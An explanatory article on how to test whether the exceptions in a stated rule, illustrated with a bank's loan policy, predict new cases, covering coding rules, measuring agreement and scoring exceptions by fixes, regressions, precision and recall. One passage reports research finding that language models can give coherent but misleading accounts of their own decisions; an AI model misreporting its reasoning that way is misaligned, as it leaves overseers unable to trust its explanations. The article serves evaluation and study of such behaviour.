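# Testing whether the exceptions in a stated rule predict new cases

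## What an exception clause claims, and how it can claim nothing

Rules often come with exceptions, as in tax codes, doctors' rules of thumb and the explanations AI systems give for their decisions. A loan officer might describe a bank's policy as "approve if income is above 40,000, unless the applicant started the job less than six months ago". The main clause is "approve if income is above 40,000". The exception clause is the part beginning with "unless", and it fires on a case that meets its condition. The speaker is the person or AI system that states the rule.

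Few general rules hold everywhere, so a speaker who can say where a rule fails knows something useful. But a speaker can also add another "unless" after every failure. The rule will then fit every past case and will not help a listener predict new ones. A useful exception clause and a useless one can look alike, so telling them apart requires testing them on cases the speaker had not seen when settling on the clause.

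### Three repairs for one failure

Suppose the officer began with the main clause alone. Its scope, the set of cases it applies to, is everyone who earns more than 40,000. An applicant who earns 30,000 is outside the scope, so the outcome of that person's loan can't count against the rule. The bank has lent to 20 people inside the scope, and 19 repaid. The twentieth, Novak, earned 52,000 and defaulted within a year. If the right decision is to approve people who will repay and refuse people who won't, Novak is a counterexample, meaning a case in the scope whose outcome contradicts the main clause.

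The officer checks the file and finds that Novak had held the job for four months and lived in postal district 12. None of the other 19 borrowers was so new to a job or lived in that district. The officer could now add "unless the applicant started the job less than six months ago", "unless the applicant lives in postal district 12", or "unless the applicant is on this list", with Novak as the only name on it. With any of these exceptions the rule gets all 20 past loans right, so the past loans give no reason to prefer one, and the exceptions can give different results only for new applicants.

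| New applicant, income above 40,000 | Six-month clause | District 12 clause | List of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind: three months in the job, district 4 | refuse | approve | approve |
| Marsh: nine years in the job, district 12 | approve | refuse | approve |
| Osei: nine years in the job, district 4 | approve | approve | approve |

The list of names will apply again only if Novak reapplies. For everyone else, the officer is still using the original rule and will repeat the original mistake. The district 12 clause predicts that people who live there will default, but Novak's address is the only evidence for it. The six-month clause predicts that people who have been in their jobs for less than six months will default, which is plausible because people often lose new jobs. That reason makes the clause more likely to be right, but doesn't test it. If the one large factory in district 12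 is about to close, the address may predict defaults better. The six-month cutoff is also partly arbitrary, since Novak's four months would fit a cutoff of five months or a year just as well.

*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026), a set of test problems about revising theories, illustrates the same choice with birds. A theory predicts that birds fly, and someone observes a penguin that does not. Exempting only that penguin leaves the theory wrong about the next one, while exempting all birds loses the correct predictions about other birds. The intended answer is to exempt penguins, but Cooper and colleagues had to stipulate this because one observation could not establish it.

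Their released evaluation has 336 tasks, and 36 of them require an exception that withdraws one challenged prediction and keeps all the others. Simple mechanical repairs solved all 336. In the revision tasks, an exception for the single observed entity was enough, so a perfect score was no evidence that the solver had found a class of cases that belong together.

A true exception is any case in the scope on which the main clause gives the wrong answer, whether or not the exception clause covers it or anyone has found it yet. If Lind would default, Lind is a true exception today, even though the bank has not yet made the loan. A predictive exception is an exception clause that picks out true exceptions among new cases better than chance, meaning better than a clause applied to the same number of applicants drawn at random. An absorbing exception covers past counterexamples but does no better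 than chance on new cases. The list of names is absorbing by construction. Whether the six-month and district 12 clauses are absorbing depends on who defaults next, so the officer cannot settle it by re-examining Novak's case.

Philosophers of science call an exception that someone adds only to save a rule "ad hoc". In ordinary English the phrase describes a motive, and in that sense all three repairs are ad hoc, including any that turn out to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces stricter meanings. For Karl Popper, a conjecture was ad hoc if someone introduced it to explain a particular difficulty and nobody could test it independently. The list of names fits that description, and the district 12 clause escapes it, because Marsh's loan would test it. Elie Zahar, writing in 1973, added a sense that covers a hypothesis with new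 consequences none of which anyone has verified, either because the tests failed or because nobody has run them. By that standard even the six-month clause is ad hoc on the day the officer writes it, and it can stop being so later. (Philosophers also dispute whether a success counts for more when the hypothesis came before the evidence.)

### Clauses that nothing can contradict

The officer could be lazier and say "approve if income is above 40,000, with some exceptions". A long run of defaults might suggest that "some" was wrong, but no single applicant's result could. If Lind defaulted, that would count as one of the exceptions, and if Lind repaid, that would fit the rule. The phrase also doesn't help a colleague decide which applicants to refuse.

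An ordinary "except" commits the speaker to much more. Trinh (2025), writing on the grammar of such phrases, separates three claims. Applied to the loans, "every applicant above 40,000 is a good risk except Novak" is true only if Novak earns more than 40,000, Novak is a bad risk, and all the other applicants above 40,000 are good risks. The last claim is easy to overlook. Some speakers claim less about the excepted cases. In Cooper and colleagues' version of the penguin problem, the exception only withdraws the prediction that penguins fly, without asserting that they cannot. A loan officer might likewise mean "do not approve on income alone" rather than "refuse". On either reading, a listener can find out which applicants the clause covers before learning whether they repaid.

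Philosophers have debated clauses that seem to lack this property under the heading of *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") laws. Earman and Roberts (1999) give the example that price rises when demand rises and supply stays constant, unless something interferes. They see little hope of a finite description of everything that would count as interference, which leaves the law with an "irredeemably vague clause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Without the clause, the law is false because exceptions exist, but with it, the law may amount only to "all As are Bs, or else not all As are Bs", which is true whatever happens.

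Marc Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, replies that an open-ended clause can have content, provided that people can justify a verdict on whether it applies to a case without first knowing the outcome. In his example, a runner named Jones says he can run a four-minute mile unless the track is muddy, his leg is injured, "or something like that". Jones then fails on a dry track with two good legs, and protests that the race took place on the third Sunday in March. The date is nothing like mud or an injury, so by making this excuse Jones shows that he attaches no definite meaning to "something like that". A loan officer who says "unless the job is new, or something like that" may be clear, as long as colleagues can agree that a fixed-term contract about to expire is similar and a district 12 address is not.

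Earman and Roberts worry that a community with a vague clause could quietly change what counts as interference as the data come in. Lange answers that explicit wording gives no guarantee either. Chemists once held that every compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Even if they had added the exception "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer", chemists who then met DNA could wrongly insist that "polymer" had always included it. The rule is protected because other chemists can argue against that reading by pointing out that DNA, unlike the standard polymers, does not repeat identical units. Lange's answer seems right, but it makes the content of a clause depend on people applying it honestly. An explicit condition at least makes a later change of meaning easier to catch.

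Another proposal lets the speaker explain each failure afterwards. In an account described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compare an "other things being equal" clause to a cheque. The speaker promises that some factor will explain each counterexample, and that there will be evidence of this factor independent of the failure itself. This promise is too easy to keep. Earman and Roberts offer the mock law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and chemists can confirm that structure independently. Gerhard Schurz shows that the same standard would admit "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo". In the bank, almost every default has a documentable cause, such as an illness or a divorce. Citing that cause afterwards explains the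 past default but doesn't help an officer sort the next applicants.

A speaker can get the same immunity from counterexamples without an "unless", by redefining words in the main clause. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1963) shows this in a classroom dialogue about Euler's theorem that, for any polyhedron, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A solid cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has two such surfaces and gives 4. One pupil declares that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and tightens the definition again as each new counterexample arrives. Another pupil mockingly proposes a "Perfect Definition", under which a polyhedron is any system of polygons for which the equation holds. Lakatos notes that a nineteenth-century mathematician, Baltzer, had seriously suggested roughly this. A bank officer would do the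 same by insisting that Novak never had a *real* income of 52,000, and counting an income as real only if its owner repays. The rule's scope would then shrink after every default, and no counterexample would be possible.

An exception can also cover so much that it leaves a rule with no cases to apply to. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) gives language models small artificial worlds in which some objects violate a default rule. The model must write one condition that exempts objects by marking them abnormal. It can always restore consistency by marking every object abnormal, but then the default applies to nothing. Batzoglou therefore also counts the exempted objects and compares that number with a computed minimum.

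### The right answer and the speaker's own decisions

So far the test of a clause has been whether the loans go bad. A listener may instead want to know what the officer will do with the next application. The same exception clause can predict one correctly and fail to predict the other.

Suppose the officer states the six-month clause, and people in new jobs do default far more often than other applicants. Over the next month, ten such people apply, all earning above 40,000, and the officer approves nine of them because they interview well. The clause helps predict which loans will default, but it predicts the officer's decisions poorly. Suppose instead that the officer states the district 12 clause and refuses everyone from the district, while a rival bank lends to the same people and finds that they repay as reliably as other borrowers. An applicant from district 12 should take that clause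 seriously when deciding where to apply, but a bank that wants to avoid losses should drop it.

The two questions need different data. Checking whether a clause gives the right answer requires knowing which new applicants would repay, and a bank usually never finds this out about applicants it refuses. Checking whether the clause matches what the speaker does requires the speaker's decisions on new applications, which are available immediately, whether or not they are good decisions.

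Researchers who study AI systems call the second question faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should make the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict, and tests this by comparing observers' predictions with and without the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models can produce coherent but misleading accounts of their decisions, that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision, and that answers vary from run to run. Because of this variation, a single contrary decision is weak evidence that a stated exception misdescribes the model.

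### Why overall accuracy hides the difference

When exceptions are rare, the three repairs differ little in how many new applicants each complete rule gets right. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 new applicants with incomes above 40,000 would default. The main clause alone is right on 970 of them, or 97.0%. The list of names matches none of them, so adding it leaves the figure unchanged. If the six-month clause applies to 20 applicants, 14 of whom would default, it corrects 14 errors and introduces 6, which brings the rule to 97.8%. If the district 12 clause applies to 10 applicants, all of whom would repay, it introduces 10 errors, and the rule still scores 96.0%.

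All three rules look excellent on overall accuracy, although one clause is right in 14 of the 20 cases where it fires, another is wrong every time, and the list never fires. An exception clause changes the rule's answer only where it fires, so a clause that fires on 2% of cases can raise or lower overall accuracy by at most two percentage points. The problem is worse in smaller samples. Among 100 new applicants, we would expect about three true exceptions. We would also expect the six-month clause to fire twice and the district 12 clause once, so a single unusual borrower could reverse the ranking. The exception clause therefore needs its own score, based on the cases where it fires and the true exceptions it misses.

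## Turning a free-text rule into parts that can be checked

Scoring an exception clause requires knowing which cases it applies to, and people rarely state rules clearly enough to show this. Suppose the loan officer says, "Usually approve if income is above 40,000, unless the applicant started the job less than six months ago, unless someone has guaranteed the loan. Don't lend to Novak again, or where there's a good reason not to." A coder, the person who breaks the rule into parts for testing, can make this rule checkable in five steps.

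1. Copy the speaker's words exactly and mark the main clause. Here it is "approve if income is above 40,000".
2. Mark each exception, wherever it appears. The one about Novak has its own sentence and no "unless", but it still tells a colleague when the main clause does not hold.
3. Rewrite each part as a yes-or-no question about a single case, which someone could answer without knowing how the case turned out. This often exposes gaps. The officer has not explained, for instance, whether a transfer within the same company starts a new job.
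4. Write down what follows from a "yes", and the order in which to ask the questions. The question about scope comes first, because an exception has no work to do on a case the main clause doesn't cover.
5. Date the sheet and freeze it before scoring. If the speaker can fill a gap, the coder should ask before this point, since a speaker who has seen the new outcomes could tailor the answer to them.

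| Part | Question about the applicant | Modifies | If yes | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main clause | Is income above 40,000? | | approve | yes |
| Exception 1 | On the day of application, had they held the job for less than six months? | main clause | refuse | yes |
| Exception 1a | Has someone guaranteed the loan? | exception 1 | approve after all | yes |
| Exception 2 | Is this Novak? | main clause | refuse | only if Novak reapplies |
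| Exception 3 | Is there a good reason to refuse? | main clause | refuse | not as it stands |

Whether a condition is part of the main clause or an exception can depend only on grammar. "Approve anyone above 40,000 who has held the job for at least six months" approves the same people as the version with the six-month "unless", though it has no exception to score. Coders should normally follow the speaker's wording. But if the officer first said "above 40,000" and added the six months after Novak defaulted, coders should count the addition as an exception however the officer phrases it. Otherwise a speaker could avoid the test by moving each new exception into the main clause, much as Lakatos's pupil did with the definition of a polyhedron.

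Order matters when two exceptions apply to the same case. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models reason with rules, gives the example of a shop that refunds items within 7 days, does not refund opened items, and still refunds defective ones. A customer who returns an opened, defective kettle on the third day presumably gets a refund. On the twentieth day, the answer depends on whether "defective" overrides only the ban on opened items or the time limit as well. Filling in the "modifies" column settles this in advance. In the loan sheet, the guarantor question modifies only exception 1, so a guarantor can't get Novak approved.

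Language models can do some of this splitting. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read the 90 numbered paragraphs of a corporate lending policy at Erste Bank, an Austrian bank, and extract every requirement that a loan application could meet or fail. The output had separate fields for when a rule applies, when its requirement lapses, and "policy exceptions", the bank's term for deviations it may permit if staff document them. Each of five runs produced 34 to 36 rules, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in all five, including all 16 that an expert had flagged as critical.

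That is good evidence that a model can repeatedly find the same rules in a carefully drafted policy, but weaker evidence about exceptions. Although rules that referred directly to one of the bank's policy exceptions got the correct exception number in every run, the count of 33 doesn't measure whether the model worded the other exceptions the same way each time. A model may also misread a paragraph the same way on all five runs, so repetition cannot replace a second coder.

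### Wordings that are hard to code

The guarantor clause can be read in two ways. It may be a nested exception, which modifies the six-month exception, so that the bank approves an applicant in a new job who has a guarantor. Or it may be a second exception to the main clause, so that the bank refuses anyone with a guarantor. The first reading makes more sense. With a less familiar rule, the coder should ask the speaker which reading is right, or else score and report both. Nested exceptions can be tested, but only with a lot of data. If 20 of 1,000 applicants above 40,000 are in new jobs, and one in ten of those has a guarantor, the guarantor clause can be tested on only two applicants.

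Exceptions also differ in what they replace the main clause's answer with. The coder records "refuse" if the six-month clause reverses the answer, and "no answer" if the clause only withdraws it, as the penguin exception does. Both versions can be tested because both imply that income is a poor guide for people in new jobs. If those people repaid as reliably as everyone else, that would count against either version. Only the reversing version also predicts which decision is right. This difference grows when there are more than two options, since "don't approve this loan" leaves open whether to refuse it or offer a smaller one.

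Some exceptions bring in a substitute rule. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) collects professional codes from medicine, law, finance and national security. In the medical codes, patients normally decide about their own treatment. When a patient's capacity to decide is impaired, the decision passes to a surrogate, who must still involve the patient as far as possible. A coder who wrote only "rule suspended" would leave out the surrogate and the duty to involve the patient. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can apply written safety policies. It requires each exception in those policies to specify the rule it overrides, the condition that triggers it and the standard that applies instead. A coding sheet can use the same three entries.

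"Usually" is a claim about how often the main clause holds, and the coder can test that claim if the officer supplies a figure, such as nine times in ten. Because it doesn't pick out any cases, it is not an exception clause and can't excuse any particular default.

"Unless there is a good reason" may or may not pick out definite cases. Lange's test for open-ended clauses like this is whether people can justify a verdict before they know the outcome. A coder can check this by giving two people the clause and the same 30 old applications, with the outcomes hidden. If they mostly pick the same applications, the phrase has a definite meaning among loan officers and the clause is testable; otherwise, the coder marks it as open. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by banning words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" from their rules. That suits benchmark writers, but coders have to work with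 the rules speakers give.

If a clause is vague, the officer has to define it before the sheet is frozen. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared language models as judges on 56 rules from an AI constitution, a written set of principles for a model's behaviour. The models disagreed on a significant number of the rules, and disagreed less when they received guidance on how to interpret them. But a coder who supplies such guidance has begun to write the exception. If "good reason" predicts new cases only after the coder defines it as "an undisclosed debt", any success is due to the coder's definition rather than the officer's rule.

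In scoring, an open clause should never fire, so the rule earns exactly what it would earn without the clause. A default that the main clause failed to predict remains an error, and the officer can't claim afterwards that there was a good reason to refuse. The coder should also report how many clauses are open, so that one precise exception doesn't make four vague ones seem credible. Hedging shouldn't earn half marks, because a speaker could then score 50% by hedging on every case. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi did give 0.5 to answers that straddled the line, which is defensible for dilemmas close to a professional boundary.

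A missing fact is a different problem from a vague clause. If a file has no start date for the job, the six-month question is clear but can't be answered. The coder should set that applicant aside and count such cases separately. Voboril's system did something similar when it checked 36 extracted rules against 11 real loan applications. Of the 396 verdicts, 25 were "missing information", mostly because a rule referred to a document the system couldn't see, and 2 were marked for manual review. However, "compliant" covered both applications that met a requirement and applications the requirement didn't apply to, which an exception test needs to separate.

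The coder marks the Novak exception as a listed case and gives it no credit for the loan that put Novak on the list. A description can also identify one person without naming them. "Unless the applicant earns 52,000, has held the job for four months and lives in district 12" may fit only Novak. Counting how many new applicants meet the condition, before looking at their outcomes, will reveal this. If none do, the test provides no evidence for or against the clause. A list of employers or postal districts should be treated differently from a list of people, since new applicants can work for a listed employer or live in a listed district.

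### Who decides whether the clause fires

A human coder, a language model or a program must then answer the frozen questions for each new case. Mistakes by this applier can make a good exception look bad. One such mistake is over-triggering, which means applying an exception when its condition is unmet, for example by refusing someone who has held the job for seven months. Another is under-triggering, which means failing to apply an exception when its condition is met. A bad exception, by contrast, picks out the wrong people even when applied correctly.

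Because exceptions are rare, a little over-triggering can make one look much less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the six-month clause was right in 14 of the 20 cases where it fired, or 70%. Suppose the applier also fires the clause on 2% of the other 980 applicants, which adds about 20 people, nearly all of whom would repay. The clause then appears to be right in only about 14 of 40 cases, or about 35%. If the applier instead under-triggers, overlooking a random half of the applicants with new jobs, the clause still appears to be right about 70% of the time, but it seems to catch about 7 defaults instead of 14.

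How often language models make these mistakes depends heavily on the task. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote 107 scenarios in which a professional must make a decision about honesty, autonomy or confidentiality. Most tested the default rule, and 24 tested exceptions. Each exception had one scenario where its condition was met, one where it was unmet and one near the boundary. One exception lets a solicitor act without a client's current instructions. In the clear case, the client is unconscious in hospital and a filing is due that day. In the case that falls short, the client has missed two calls and nothing is urgent. Twelve models answered each scenario ten times, and three language models judged the answers. The models under-triggered in 3.5% of the relevant responses and over-triggered in 1.3%.

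Those rates are low, but the judges disagreed too often for the gap between the rates to mean much. Across the main set of scenarios, pairs of judges disagreed on roughly 5% to 9% of responses, more often than either error occurred. The scenarios also did not include the professional rules, so a model could under-trigger just because it didn't know an exception existed.

Zhang and colleagues did give models the rules, but their task proved much harder. Their test pairs policies at three levels of difficulty with 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, and a model must list every rule the chatbot broke. At the first level, the model can judge each rule independently. The second level keeps those rules and adds exceptions, along with conditions that make other rules stricter. The third rewrites the policy in the vocabulary of an invented regulatory framework. GPT-5.5 listed exactly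 the right rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

The policies also grew from 16 rules on average to 29 between the first two levels, so exceptions alone may not explain that drop. But at the second level, exceptions were the largest source of errors for most models, although they made up only about a fifth of the rules. A common error was applying an exception when its condition wasn't met. In one example, an exception applied only if the user asked exclusively about how to balance religious freedom against child welfare. The user also asked for detailed criteria for identifying child abuse in exorcisms, but GPT-5.5 applied the exception anyway, matching it to the first question and missing the word "exclusively". Errors of this kind accounted for 43% of the GPT-5.5 exception failures that Zhang and colleagues sampled.

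A coder can fix such a condition by splitting it into two questions, one of which is "Did the user ask for anything else?" Asking about one rule at a time also seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues did this, and gathered the relevant parts of the policy for the model, GPT-5.5's exact matches at the second level rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built for checking content against policies, went from 2.0% to 42.3%. However, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on the independent rules at the first level.

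Prompting a model to look harder for exceptions can add more errors than it removes. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested nested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Their company, Aethis, develops a rule engine as an alternative to language models for this task. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 61 of 68 scenarios about an invented spacecraft law, and all seven errors were rejections of cases that qualified. Ten further attempts at each of the seven produced no correct answers, so a majority vote would not have helped. A prompt that told the model to evaluate exemptions independently cut the wrongful rejections from 7 to 4 but introduced 20 wrongful acceptances. By April, most of the original failures no longer occurred under the same model name. Anyone who uses a language model to apply a rule should therefore record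 its version and the date, and run all the cases together.

Models also add requirements that aren't in the rule. *CompliBench* (2026), a test of language models as judges of whether chatbots follow their guidelines, includes cases where GPT-5 required exact wording although the guideline allowed a paraphrase. It also includes cases of under-triggering, where the judge penalised the chatbot for not meeting a requirement that an earlier step had removed.

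Programs avoid this kind of inconsistency, if someone can translate the rule correctly. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had a language model turn each policy into a logic program once. For each query, a second model extracted facts such as the weight of a bag, and a solver applied the rules and exceptions. On airline baggage fees, accuracy was between 94% and 100% with three of the four models that extracted facts, while no model that read the policy directly exceeded 38%. On income tax, all four fact-extracting models scored 31%, which suggests a fault in the program they shared, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. On workplace conduct, where the rules require more judgement, the program gave no consistent advantage because a model still had to make that judgement when it extracted the facts.

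In the loan example, a program should calculate how long the applicant has held the job, and a person or a model should decide whether an internal transfer counts as a new job. Human coders can investigate an unclear file, but they are slow. They should not see the outcomes, because they may read the clause generously if they know who defaulted. They may not make fewer mistakes than models on complicated policies. Domain experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed for Zhang and colleagues, but nobody measured how well people do the full task unaided.

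The applier should also report separately whether a clause applies and what follows if it does. Voboril's system found 11 of 13 known policy exceptions in the real applications. In one of the two it missed, the model identified the exception but returned "compliant" because the application already disclosed it. The system also tended to flag too much, which Voboril considers preferable to overlooking violations. That may well suit a bank that wants prompts for human review, but in a test of exceptions every false alarm counts unfairly against the speaker.

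### Measuring agreement on the exceptions alone

Two coders should fill in the sheet independently, and two appliers should then answer its questions for at least a sample of the same cases. The agreement figure has to cover only the exception questions. Nearly everyone will agree on whether an income is above 40,000, so a figure that pools all the questions will look high even if the appliers can't agree on who has a new job.

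Raw agreement is misleading here too. Suppose two appliers each fire the six-month clause on 4 of 100 applicants, with only 2 applicants in common. They agree on 96 of the 100, but 94 of those are applicants for whom neither fired the clause. Of the 6 for whom at least one did, they agree on only 2.

Researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If both appliers invoked the clause at random for 4% of people, they would agree 0.04² + 0.96² = 92.3% of the time, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) prefer Gwet's AC1, because kappa can fall towards zero when one answer is very common, even if raw agreement is high. They report it separately for each criterion their judges applied, which is worth copying. AC1 uses the same formula but estimates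 chance agreement here as 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7%, which gives 0.96. That is too high for rare exceptions, because it mostly reflects agreement about people the clause doesn't concern. The plain count of 2 out of 6 should appear next to whichever statistic a coder chooses.

A few invented applicants can help locate the source of a disagreement. The coder might write one who has held the job for five months, one who has held it for seven, and one who transferred within the same company four months ago, and supply all the relevant facts for each. Nobody needs to know whether these people would repay, only whether the clause applies to them. If the appliers agree on the invented applicants but not on the real ones, the bank's files are probably incomplete. If they disagree only about the transfer, the officer's wording is at fault. If one of them gets the seven-month case wrong, that applier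 needs replacing.

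## Scoring the exception clause separately from the main clause

Once a coder has frozen the sheet and an applier has answered its questions for every new case, scoring an exception is mostly counting. For each case in the scope, the coder works out the answer from the main clause alone and the answer from the main clause with the exception, and compares both with the right answer. There are four possible results:

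- A fix is an error that the exception corrects. If Lind, who is three months into a job, would default, the six-month clause earns a fix by refusing the loan.
- A regression is a right answer that the exception spoils. If Lind would repay, the same refusal is a regression.
- A preserve is a right answer that the exception leaves alone, such as approving Osei, who has nine years in the job, if Osei would repay.
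- A miss is an error that the exception leaves standing. If Osei would default, the six-month clause has missed a true exception.

The four names come from Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, who use them to audit rules that language models follow. They also give a simple formula for an exception's effect on accuracy. Let F, R, P and M be the numbers of fixes, regressions, preserves and misses, and let N be their sum. The main clause alone is right on P + R cases, because every regression is a case it had right. With the exception, the rule is right on P + F cases. The change in accuracy is therefore

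((P + F) − (P + R)) / N = (F − R) / N

or fixes minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. The preserves cancel out, so a rule that was already right thousands of times earns its exception nothing. N should include only cases in the scope. Adding 600 applicants who earn less than 40,000 would make the exception's effect look smaller without changing a single decision.

The same counting can test whether a clause matches the officer's own behaviour, with the officer's decision in place of the right answer.

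### Precision and recall on 400 loans

Suppose 400 new people with incomes above 40,000 apply, and the bank lends to all of them as a test. Of these, 40 default, a higher rate than in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants. The main clause alone is right on 360 of the 400, or 90%. The table shows the results when the officer adds one exception to it. The clause "unless the applicant is self-employed" is a new candidate.

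| | Six-month clause | District 12 clause | Self-employment clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Fixes | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| Regressions | 20 | 18 | 28 |
| Misses | 10 | 38 | 28 |
| Preserves | 340 | 342 | 332 |
| Exception precision | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Exception recall | 75% | 5% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the whole rule | 92.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% |

Exception precision is the share of cases flagged by the exception that are true exceptions, which is 30 out of 50 for the six-month clause. Exception recall is the share of true exceptions that the clause flags, here 30 out of 40. The formula gives the change in accuracy as (30 − 20) / 400, or 2.5 percentage points.

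Recall and precision are each easy to inflate alone. An exception that fired on all 400 applicants would have 100% recall but 10% precision. One that fired on a single applicant who went on to default would have 100% precision but 2.5% recall. The list of names fires on none of the 400, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero). The coder should record the precision as "never fired", because entering 0% would rank the list below the district 12 clause, which turned 18 good borrowers away.

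Here too, the whole rule's accuracy doesn't show a difference between two clauses. The district 12 and self-employment clauses each lower it to 86.0%, because each causes 16 more regressions than fixes. But self-employed applicants defaulted three times as often as applicants in general, while applicants in district 12 defaulted at exactly the general rate.

### How precise an exception has to be

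An exception carries information if its precision is higher than the base rate, the share of all cases in the scope that are true exceptions. Here the base rate is 10%. The six-month clause covered 50 applicants, 30 of them defaulters, while a random 50 would include about 5. The district 12 clause covered 20 applicants, 2 of them defaulters, which is about the number expected in a random 20. On this evidence the district 12 clause is an absorbing exception, while the other two are predictive.

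A clause can also beat the base rate by luck. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, describe a program that learns medical rules from patient records, and they measure luck directly. They ask how likely it is that a random selection of the same size would do at least as well. If a clause fires on s cases, c of them are true exceptions, and the base rate is p, this probability is

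the sum, for i from c to s, of C(s, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ˢ⁻ⁱ

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of s. For the district 12 clause the result is about 61%, so lots would usually do as well. For the self-employment clause it is about 0.04%, and for the six-month clause it is far below one in a billion. Gaines and Compton's program uses the figure to choose among many possible conditions on the same records, and a program that tries enough conditions will find some that look good by chance. The figure is easier to trust when a coder calculates it once, on new cases, for a clause that the speaker has already fixed.

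An informative exception can still make a rule worse. The self-employment clause changes "approve" to "refuse" for 40 applicants, 28 of whom would have repaid. When there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally bad, an exception improves the rule only if it corrects more decisions than it makes wrong, which requires a precision above 50%. The self-employment clause has a precision of 30%, so it is informative about self-employed applicants but is a bad reason to refuse them all.

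(The order of the two thresholds depends on the main clause being right most of the time. If it were wrong on 70% of cases, even an exception that fired at random would improve it, and the officer would do better to reverse the main clause.)

Precision above 50% also doesn't show how much an exception improves accuracy. A clause that applied to one defaulter and nobody else would have higher precision than the six-month clause but would raise accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

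#### When one error costs more than the other

A bank usually loses more on a default than it loses by turning away a good customer. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for such choices, which is to pick the answer with the lowest expected cost. Let D be the cost of lending to someone who defaults and G the cost of refusing someone who would repay. If a share p of the people on whom the clause fires would default, approving one of them costs p × D on average, and refusing costs (1 − p) × G. Refusing is cheaper when

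p > G / (D + G)

With equal costs this gives 50% again. If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the required precision drops to 20%, and the self-employment clause becomes worth having. Its 12 fixes save the equivalent of 48 lost customers and its 28 regressions cost 28, for a net saving of 20. The six-month clause saves 100, and the district 12 clause still loses 10.

At a ratio of nine to one, the required precision is 10%, which is the base rate. The district 12 clause then breaks even, but so does refusing all 400 applicants. Once the ratio is that high, the bank should reconsider the main clause. If insurance instead covered most of the loss on a default, so that a lost customer cost four times as much as a default, an exception would need a precision above 80%, and the six-month clause would cost the bank more than it saved.

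None of this changes how often people in new jobs default. A coder who reports the precision, the base rate and the counts of fixes and regressions lets each reader apply their own costs. Many other scores would be redundant. Fürnkranz and Flach, in *ROC 'n' Rule Learning*, show that most of the common measures for choosing rules are equivalent either to precision or to a cost-weighted difference between the numbers of right and wrong cases a rule covers, such as the net saving above.

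#### Exceptions that withdraw an answer or choose among several

Some exceptions only withdraw the main clause's answer, as when the officer means "do not approve on income alone". Precision and recall are calculated as before, but accuracy needs a penalty for giving no answer. If sending an application to a senior colleague counts as a fifth of a wrong decision, the exception improves the score when its precision is above 20%. The self-employment clause would then be a good reason for a second look, even if both kinds of wrong decision count equally.

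With three or more possible answers, an exception clause can fire on a true exception and still give the wrong answer. Suppose the bank can approve, refuse or offer a smaller loan. An applicant who should have received a smaller loan is a true exception to "approve", but if the clause changes the answer to "refuse", the answer is still wrong. The case counts as a miss even though the clause fired, and it still raises the clause's precision. If the clause gives the right new answer on only half of the true exceptions it finds, its precision must be above 67% to improve the rule when all errors count equally. The coder should therefore report the share of firings that fix an error alongside the precision.

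### Dividing credit when several exceptions fire

Rules with several exceptions raise a further problem, because two exceptions may cover the same person. Suppose the officer adds "unless the applicant moved home in the past three months" to the rule with the six-month clause. People often move for a new job, so the two exceptions overlap.

Adding the recent-move clause to the six-month clause lowers the rule's net gain from 10 to 6, even though the recent-move clause has a precision of 58% on its own. It applies to 24 of the 400 applicants, with 14 fixes and 10 regressions. The six-month clause already covers 16 of those 24, including 12 of the 14 defaulters. Of the 8 applicants that only the recent-move clause covers, 2 would default and 6 would repay. The rule with both exceptions therefore has 32 fixes and 26 regressions.

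The most direct way to measure what each exception contributes is to remove one exception at a time and rescore the rule. If the applier has answered the coding sheet's questions separately, the new score can be calculated from the existing answers. If a language model reads the whole rule at once, someone has to run the model again without that exception. Another method is to have the applier cite the exception behind each decision, and to credit that exception. When a decision cites two exceptions, each can receive full or half credit.

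| Net gain credited to | Six-month clause | Recent-move clause | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for every case covered | +10 | +4 | +14 |
| Half credit for shared cases | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Loss of net gain when the clause is removed | +2 | −4 | −2 |

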